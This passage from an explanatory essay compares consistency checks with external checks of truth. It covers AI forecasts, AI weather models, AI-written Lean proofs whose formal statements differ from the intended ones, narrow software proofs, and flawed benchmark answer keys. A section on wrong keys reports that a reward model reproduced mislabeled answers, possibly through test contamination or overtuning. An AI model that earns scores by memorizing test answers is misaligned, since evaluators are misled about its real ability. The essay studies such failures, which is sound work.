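| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
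| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revising with the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the two methods that removed every violation, one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. The reduction came when GPT-5.1 had to revise the forecasts to satisfy the rules using only the questions and the original numbers. The trained model did much better, but it kept its full gain when the researchers stopped rewarding consistency. It lost most of the gain when they removed the reasoning, which contained the evidence from GPT-5.1's searches.

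Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from using the evidence better. Even the related questions were not essential, since a version given ten forecasts of the *same* question improved the Brier score by 8.9%, and the difference between that and the main result could easily be chance. Still, Yuan and colleagues' method shows that a forecaster can become far more consistent without losing accuracy. That is valuable in itself, because someone making a decision can't use two forecasts that contradict each other.

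Training for accuracy has mixed effects on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast and ran Paleka and colleagues' checks before and after training. The guaranteed profit fell by 75% on the conjunction check but rose by 46% on negation.

### Two kinds of competence in people

Psychologists compared these two standards in studies of human judgment long before anyone applied them to language models. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence competence, the ability to make judgments that follow logic and probability theory, from correspondence competence, the ability to make judgments that match the facts. Dunwoody (2009) writes in *Introduction to the special issue* that Hammond wanted researchers to accept both kinds of criteria equally. Psychologists can test judgments against both without deciding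 what makes a judgment true.

Hammond thought the distinction explained why psychologists disagreed about how good human judgment is, since a person could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Researchers who followed Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky mostly tested coherence and found many errors. Those who followed Egon Brunswik compared people's judgments with conditions in the world.

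One well-known test of coherence is a problem about breast cancer. In a group of women having routine screening, 1% have the disease. The screening test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do about 95 of the other 990. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore about 8 in 103, or 7.8%. Many doctors give a much higher figure, but a doctor who gets this wrong may still be excellent at reading scans, because combining probabilities and reading scans are separate skills.

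Studies that measured both coherence and accuracy mostly found weak links between them, as Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment?*. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, also describe the evidence as favouring theories on which accurate judgments need not be coherent. Yet coherence has proved useful for combining forecasts. A weak sign of who is knowledgeable can be worth using when there are many people to choose from, and in some studies, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence tests made the group's forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* notes that adjusting people's probabilities to make them coherent also helps.

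Mellers and colleagues started with people known to be accurate and tested their coherence. Superforecasters are the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In two surveys, the researchers compared them with ordinary forecasters and university students on problems like the one about breast cancer. The superforecasters did as well as the other groups or better. But they also had higher intelligence scores than the average forecaster and had worked in teams that shared information, either of which could explain their accuracy. The correlations between language models are also open to other explanations, so neither result shows that coherence makes forecasts accurate.

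AI forecasters have probably caught up with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results that fit the two being equally accurate better than AI being more accurate. The comparison depends on extrapolation, because the benchmark's organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

### Weather forecasts and physical balance

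Mellers and colleagues note that experts who get regular, clear feedback, such as meteorologists, predict better. AI weather models also get a great deal of feedback, because they learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They make longer forecasts by treating each prediction as the new starting point. Unlike conventional models, most AI models don't calculate the next state from the equations of physics, so the winds, temperatures and pressures they predict may be inconsistent with one another.

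Forecasters usually judge the accuracy of a hurricane forecast by the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. The US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with a "best track", which its analysts reconstruct for each storm from satellite images, aircraft measurements and other observations. This tests only correspondence, so a model that puts the storm in the right place gets full credit even if the wind and pressure it predicts around the storm could not occur together.

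Meteorologists can test this second property before the forecast weather occurs. One test uses geostrophic balance. In large weather systems away from the equator, the force from pressure differences nearly cancels the Coriolis force, caused by the Earth's rotation, so the pressure pattern roughly determines the wind. At 45 degrees latitude, if the height of a pressure surface falls by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres, the wind should be about 9.5 metres per second. A forecast of 20 metres per second would fit badly with the model's own pressures.

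Another test uses hydrostatic balance, in which the upward force from pressure nearly cancels gravity. Under this balance, a layer of air between two pressure levels thickens as it warms. Between 850 and 500 hectopascals, roughly 1.5 to 5.5 kilometres above sea level, one degree of warming adds about 16 metres. If a model warms this layer without thickening it, its temperatures and pressures conflict.

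Unlike the laws of probability, these balances hold only approximately in real air, so a forecast can be too balanced as well as too unbalanced. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) therefore measures how much a model's imbalance exceeds that of a reference dataset, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model.

The developers of Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an early AI weather model, reported smaller errors than the leading conventional model, including for storm tracks. But *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that its winds were too weak and became weaker the further ahead it forecast. The part of the wind that departs from geostrophic balance shrank more than the rest. The study concluded that the model's wind and pressure forecasts became increasingly inconsistent with one another.

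Training helps explain how these models' forecasts can score well while describing unrealistic weather. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, with winds of 40 metres per second in the town it hits and none in the other. A forecast of 40 for A and 0 for B has a total squared error of 0 half the time and 3,200 the other half, an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 for both towns has an error of 800 every time. A model trained to minimise squared error will learn to give the second forecast, although it describes weather that certainly won't happen. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that most models trained this way lose energy, as one would expect from averaging possible outcomes.

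Smoothing may also account for some of the apparent imbalance. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) examined three newer models, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. All three were closer to geostrophic balance than full-resolution ERA5 at most heights, ArchesWeather by a wide margin. But AI models lack small-scale detail, where departures from balance are common. When the researchers smoothed ERA5 to the same level of detail, most of the differences disappeared. The study didn't include Pangu-Weather, so it doesn't overturn the 2023 result, but it makes broken physics a less likely explanation for this kind of difference. For forecasts of up to ten days, deterministic AI models, which give a single forecast rather than a range, are at least as close to hydrostatic balance as ERA5 in the layer between 850 and 500 hectopascals.

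*Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) ran a published AI model far beyond the range of ordinary forecasts, until its predictions broke down. A measurable departure from hydrostatic balance preceded the breakdown. The problem could be detected beforehand without observations, because the model's own temperatures and pressures had become inconsistent with each other. Imbalance also developed in all five of the other models in a preliminary test, and correcting it made four of them more stable or improved their long-term temperatures. The absence of a breakdown was less informative, since two models, SFNO and Aurora, stayed stable without any correction but their winds and temperatures lost some of the variation that real weather has.

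## Machine-checked proofs: what was proved and what was meant

Mathematicians accept a theorem when it follows from, or is entailed by, axioms and definitions they already accept. They can't test it by waiting for an outcome, as forecasters can test a hurricane forecast. Entailment is one of the stronger forms of coherence, and a computer can check it completely, so coherence comes closer to being enough to establish truth in mathematics than anywhere else. The main remaining risk is that the theorem proved is not the one people had in mind.

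### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It can be used to prove, for example, that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, a number is even if it is twice some whole number. If *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*) by the distributive law, so *a* + *b* is even. A Lean proof must justify each step by a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

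This check does not depend on what "even" means to a reader. If someone had defined "even" as four times some whole number, the same proof would pass with 4 in place of 2, and the theorem would still be labelled "the sum of two even numbers is even". Most Lean proofs therefore take their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that experts have reviewed. Mathlib holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

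Lean lets people leave gaps in a proof while they work on it. The tutorial *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof of any goal, even a false one. Before relying on a finished proof, people list the axioms it uses to check for any remaining `sorry`.

AI has made machine-checked proofs much faster to write. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of that theorem in 11 days.

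### Why mathematicians accept a proof nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove it and released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

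Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Lean's own kernel accepted the export, as did several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages. The reasoning is the same as with independent witnesses. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one checker would hopefully not be in another. This mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, `con-leche`, which comes with its own formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

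Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are trusting software and the people who ran it. But anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check, and it covers every step, which human referees can rarely claim to have done for a long proof.

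Friedman's complaint is stronger as a point about understanding. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof, and that written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they will probably need years to understand why.

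### Truth and provability

Some philosophers think coherence may be the right account of truth in mathematics even if it is wrong for claims about people and the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this partial coherentism and cites Crispin Wright, who finds it attractive for mathematics, morality and statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently. In all three areas, one can plausibly deny that there are objective facts for the statements to match. Few people have worked the idea out for mathematics. Intuitionism comes close, since intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if some mental construction proves it.

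On the simplest version of the coherence view, a mathematical statement is true if and only if the accepted axioms prove it. The standard objection comes from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when those axioms do not prove G.

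Suppose the axioms did prove G. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so we can code it as a number, and the axioms are strong enough to prove that this number codes a proof of G. They would then also prove that G is false, so they would be inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, they don't prove G. G is true exactly when they don't prove it, so it is a truth of arithmetic that they can't prove. This holds whichever axioms we chose, including Lean's.

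Consistency alone is an even worse account of mathematical truth. Because the axioms don't prove G, we can add "G is false" to them without creating a contradiction. The new set is consistent but contains a false statement about whole numbers, much like Russell's coherent novel. If someone gave Lean that extra axiom, its kernel would check proofs that use it the same way it checks any others.

A defender of the view can strengthen the axioms by adding the assumption that they are consistent. The new set proves G, though it has an unprovable sentence of its own. Intuitionists have a better answer, because they never tied truth to one list of axioms. For someone who already accepts that the axioms are consistent, the argument of the last two paragraphs is a proof of G. Gödel's theorem therefore refutes the claim that truth is provability in a fixed system, but not the claim that truth is provability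 by whatever means mathematicians could come to accept. The drawback of the second claim is that no single program can check for provability in this broad sense.

The coherence view is more tempting for a statement like the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and it is much less clear that the hypothesis is either true or false than that statements about whole numbers are.

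None of this is a reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted, since Gödel's theorem is about truths that lack proofs. His second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker is sound has to assume something beyond that system. The proof for `con-leche` assumes set theory, which is about as safe an assumption as mathematicians have, because they already rely on it for nearly everything else.

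### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not whether the statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. The second question became a public issue in late 2025.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Some were ambiguous, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Google DeepMind keeps a collection of such problems stated in Lean. One night in November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave several of them to Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic. As Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, he woke to an email saying that Aristotle had solved problem 124.

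The problem starts with a finite set of whole numbers called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. From each base we may take any of its powers, each at most once, and then add them all up. The question is whether these sums include every whole number from some point on. The table follows Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, which now lists two versions separately.

| Part of the statement | Version Aristotle proved | Harder version |
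|---|---|---|
| Bases | Finitely many different whole numbers, each at least 3 | The same |
| Size condition | The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1 | The same |
| Common factors | No condition | No number above 1 divides all the bases (`D.gcd id = 1`) |
| Powers allowed | From *d*⁰ = 1 upward (`sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0`) | From *d*ᵏ upward, for any *k* of at least 1 (`sumsOfDistinctPowers d k`) |
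| Conclusion | The sums include every sufficiently large whole number | The same |

The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the size condition exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the first version, we can make 5 as 1 + 4. In the second, with *k* = 1, the smallest available numbers are 3, 4 and 7, so 5 is impossible. This one exception doesn't settle the harder version, which allows finitely many.

The problem is easy when 1 is available. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, pointed out that the version Aristotle solved follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Suppose an endless list of whole numbers in ascending order starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1. Then we can make every positive whole number by adding entries, using each at most once.

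To apply the criterion, we put the powers of all the bases in one list and pick any entry *x*. For each base *d*, let *d*ᵐ be the first power that is at least *x*. The smaller powers of *d* add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires. If the powers start at *d*¹ instead, the sum for each base is smaller by 1, so the total can be less than *x* − 1 and the argument fails.

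The common-factor condition matters for the same reason. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 meet the size condition. This is enough when 1 is available, but without it every sum is even, so no odd number can be represented.

The harder version comes from Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. Erdős restated the problem with different conditions in two collections published in 1997, and Aristotle's theorem answers the restated version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's Zulip forum, Bloom commented that Erdős may have been thinking of the harder version and miswritten it. Bloom called this speculation and noted, as a reason to doubt it, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so Erdős and his coauthors may have overlooked it.

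Alexeev could describe the formal statement as a faithful version, even a strengthening, of the problem on Bloom's website, while others called it a weaker version of the problem, because they were comparing it with different texts. The case is therefore not a plain mistranslation into Lean. Neither version contains the other, since the solved one also covers bases with a common factor. Lean could not settle whether Aristotle had solved "Erdős's problem", because that is a historical question about what Erdős asked, and the evidence is in his papers. The harder version still appeared to be open when Alexeev wrote in December 2025.

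### How often the statements differ

Alexeev also found ordinary mistakes. The Lean version of problem 480 required *m* to be nonzero when it should have required *n* to be nonzero, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this error. The Lean version of problem 56 omitted a hypothesis, so it failed for parameters as small as 2, whereas the real counterexample that mathematicians found in 1994 had a parameter of 212. Alexeev wrote that such errors were more common than he had expected, but he didn't count them.

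In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London counts cases of a related problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries.

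The figure of 13% is not an error rate for translation. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard thinks some of the formal proofs were simply unfinished. It also leaves out subtler mismatches, where the code appears to state the main theorem but gets a condition wrong. Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet checked the release systematically for those, though he had no reason to expect failures. For a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" and takes the headline result as proved, 13% is the smallest share of cases in which that would be a mistake. (OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.)

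In the forum discussion, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI system on every statement in DeepMind's collection and reporting, among other things, how many turned out to be misstated. This would come closer to giving a rate of misstatement, but it would still leave out misstated problems that the system could neither prove nor refute.

### Checking that a statement is faithful

The obvious way to check a short statement is to have an expert read it. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that, for positive integers, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because Lean lets users state false claims. Anyone who knows Lean would spot the mistake.

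A Lean statement is much harder to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. What the theorem means in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. They include the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

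He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a fairly good argument from coherence. If the definition of one sporadic group were slightly off, the list would probably omit a group that exists, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a mistake that let extra groups onto the list would leave the theorem true and perhaps easier to prove. The same asymmetry applies whenever people use a prover to test statements. A prover can expose a statement that is accidentally false, like the one for problem 480, but if a statement is accidentally easy, the prover proves it and people may celebrate the result without noticing the mistake.

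An unexpectedly short proof can be a sign that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Soon after the news broke, Buzzard remarked on how short Aristotle's proof was and asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Shortness is only a hint, though, because an old problem may have an easy solution that people missed.

Other tools check that people proved the theorem they claimed to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This prevents a changed definition in a library of 17 million lines from going unnoticed. It can't detect an error in the reference statement itself, so the communities relied on earlier review of that statement by experts in Lean and number theory.

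Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statements by removing one clause at a time to see what goes wrong. For example, Mathlib's version excludes the zeta function's "trivial" zeros at −2, −4 and so on, and the hypothesis would be false without that clause. This method shows what each clause is for, but it can't show that a clause is missing. It is most useful for the three statements about a wider family of functions, which belong to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, because their wording comes from Alpöge's release and the communities' certification covers only the classical hypothesis as Mathlib states it.

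Authors can also state how their theorem differs from others. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes a disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The entry lists the three standard axioms the proof uses and notes that the theorem is weaker than another formal version of the same result. From the list of axioms alone, a reader could tell that the proof has no gaps, but not that a stronger version exists.

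### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programs are mathematical objects too, so people can prove things about them. They first write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. Like a theorem, a specification can be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program many partly random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some of the library's functions.

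EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 entry points, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. This means it doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion (a check that programmers add to stop the program if something has gone wrong). The proofs apply only within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor (an open chip design) running Linux.

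The proofs offer far more than testing can. A 64 MB input has about 500 million bits, so there are around 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly for that build. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Someone deciding whether to rely on one of these libraries still has several things to check. The 239 entry points average about two per library, so the proof may not cover the functions a product calls. Claude fixed some of the bugs before proving anything, and an older release may still contain them. Most phones and laptops don't use RISC-V chips, and the same source compiled for another processor is a different program, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. A product may also accept inputs larger than 64 MB.

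The property is narrow. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy it, as long as it exited normally and no assertion failed. So would a library that accepted every digital signature as valid, including forged ones. To rule these out, an evaluator needs a stronger specification or ordinary tests of the output.

The proof also depends on a model of the processor and operating system. If a real chip handles some instruction differently from the model, even a flawless proof may not apply to a program running on that chip. Engineers can look for such differences by running the same instructions on the model and on a physical chip and comparing the results.

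## Answer keys that contain errors

Most AI outputs don't come with a proof, so testers mark them against an answer key, which can be wrong. In a 2026 audit of physics questions, most of a leading model's apparent mistakes turned out to be faults in the tests.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. That July, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

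The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to fully check the questions' accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its own checks.

The organisers probably increased the share of wrong keys by accepting only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models know the answers to 80%. Of the 950 questions with correct keys, the models fail 190. They also "fail" nearly all of the other 50, because a right answer doesn't match a wrong key. The finished test then has about 240 questions, and 21% of its keys are wrong, compared with 5% of those submitted. If the models knew 95% of the answers, about half the keys would be wrong.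 *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes the same effect in sets of images that developers chose because models had misclassified them.

The benchmark's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), replied in an appendix to *Humanity's Last Exam*, acknowledging a five-minute limit on the original reviews. In their later checks, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rose to 25% when one expert's dissent counted as disagreement, so part of the difference from FutureHouse's result may come from the rule for counting disagreements. They also announced HLE-Rolling, an edition that would incorporate corrections.

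A larger correction, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba in February 2026. It kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Outside experts judged each question, several models tried to answer it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Some revisions changed only the explanation printed with the answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%.

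One of these revisions concerned a method in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the larger model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original key gave a rate below 1, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the drafting and checking steps. The new key gives exactly 1, as the mathematics implies. The old answer may well be true of real chips, so whether it was an error depends on whether the question was about the algorithm or the hardware.

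For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists at Yale and elsewhere examine 98 HLE physics questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. They attributed 86 of the failures to a faulty question or key, 4 to the program that marked the answers, and only 8 to the model. On another benchmark, PHYBench, the marking program caused most of the failures. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

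After the physicists removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because there were fewer questions, since the model had about 96 accepted answers per attempt on the original 202 questions and about 91 on the remaining 116. The physicists also checked only questions the model failed, so any wrong key it happened to match stayed in the test. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, is better evidence because they repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. The model's score on that test rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

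### One hundred wrong keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. Model A answers 950 questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the key's. Model B answers 900 correctly, and on the other 100 it gives the same wrong answers as the key. The table also includes a model that is always right and Model C, which is right as often as Model B but makes mistakes unrelated to the key's.

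| Model | Questions it gets right | Matches on the 900 correct keys | Matches on the 100 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| A | 950 | 855 | 0 to 5 | 85.5% to 86% |
| B | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 900 | 810 | 0 to 10 | 81% to 82% |

On the questions where the key is wrong, Model A gives about 95 right answers, all of which are marked wrong. Its 5 wrong answers earn a point only if they happen to match the key. The test still correctly ranks A above C, so errors in a key may do little harm to comparisons between models that don't share them. But it ranks Model B above a model that is always right. No model can score more than 90% without repeating some of the key's errors.

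RVL-CDIP is the standard test for sorting scanned documents into types such as letters, invoices and CVs. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet the best reported model matches the labels 98.8% of the time. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must have reproduced nearly nine-tenths of the wrong labels, and its real accuracy can't be above 90.7%.

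A model could learn these errors because the training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model can sometimes recall the label from training. Lawyers had also stamped an identification code on most pages. A program that used only these codes got 69% of the labels right, and a model trained on the original labels relied on the codes mostly where the label was wrong.

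Errors also spread when developers build new tests from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They flagged questions where more capable models were less likely to match the key, because the key is then probably wrong. They found mistakes from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, in later benchmarks that had copied its answers. In another flagged case, the reply marked as better in the key stated that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

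Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model in Land and Bikel's study, resembled Model B. It agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which from the answers alone.

After combining the opinions of several other models, GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 labels the method ranked as most suspicious were wrong. But a misconception common to strong models would make a correct label look wrong to the method, and could also lead the judging models to agree that it was wrong.

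### What makes a check external

An external check needs a record that depends on the fact itself and not on the model or the texts it learned from. A recorded thermometer reading of boiling water meets this condition. If the water had boiled at a different temperature, the reading would have been different, regardless of what was in any textbook or model output. Neurath and Hempel would point out that the person who reads the thermometer still ends up with a belief, but the water's temperature helped cause that belief.

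The table compares four common checks by this standard.

| Check | Is there an independent route from the fact? | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's opinion | No | Very little | The models share a mistake |
| A published source | Only if the model did not learn from the same source | A reader's time, often an expert's | The source is wrong, or the reader misunderstands it |
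| Running the code | Yes, for the behaviour that the tests cover | Writing good tests | The tests accept a faulty program |
| A new measurement | Yes | Equipment, staff and sometimes years | The instrument or the definition is wrong |

Another model's opinion can help find keys that deserve a closer look. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 medical questions, most of which other models had disagreed on or missed. It wasn't shown the models' answers or which group each question came from. It flagged 136 keys, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, also rejected 125 of them. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking, as with Models A and C.

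At least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer to 94 of the questions that every model had missed. The reviewer upheld the objection to the key in 59 of these cases, and in 45 of them it gave the same answer as those models. In those cases, either the key is wrong or the reviewer made the same mistake as the other models, which is quite possible given the earlier results on correlated errors. Doctors will have to decide which, and the researchers have released the flagged questions for them to review.

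Models can also miss errors that a person would see. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, for most of the images, two model judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had found, but in one collection, ImageNet-A, they found almost none. A model trained on the labels under audit is an even worse judge. Larson and Leach tried a standard method that flags labels to which such a model assigns a low probability. It caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the mistakes that followed a pattern.

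A published source is usually better, because someone may have observed the fact and written it down. Checking against it works well when a model reproduces its training data incorrectly. But if the source is wrong and the model learned the error from it, the model's answer will pass the check.

Checking an answer key for errors can take a lot of work. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions, each with at least two web links from different people. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google prepared a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), and found that some of the original links were invalid or irrelevant, including one that led to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible.

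After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left. They compared the answer keys with the linked pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. They then removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and another 44 where no source gave a number within 5% of the key. These removals make up 12% of the questions, but that is not the share of wrong keys, because some of the removed questions were only ambiguous and the team corrected other keys without removing the question. They had also favoured difficult questions at earlier stages, which tends to raise the share of errors.

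Some keys were too exact. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The key has 200, but a model answered that she classified three a minute, or 180 an hour. Both numbers are probably rounded. Haas and colleagues accepted a range of values for numerical answers, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

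Running code is a much more direct check, since the program either produces the required output or doesn't. SWE-bench, for example, has models repair faults in real software and then runs the project's tests on each repair. But a test checks only the cases its author thought of. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers added more tests and exposed incorrect repairs that SWE-bench had accepted. It also found errors in benchmarks where the same faulty logic had produced the reference answer and then checked it, so running the program could not reveal the fault.

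Auditors can find more of these problems by examining a model's attempt at a task. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found more major faults in coding and agent benchmarks when its automated auditor also read the record of an agent's attempt. Removing the faulty tasks changed model rankings on public leaderboards.

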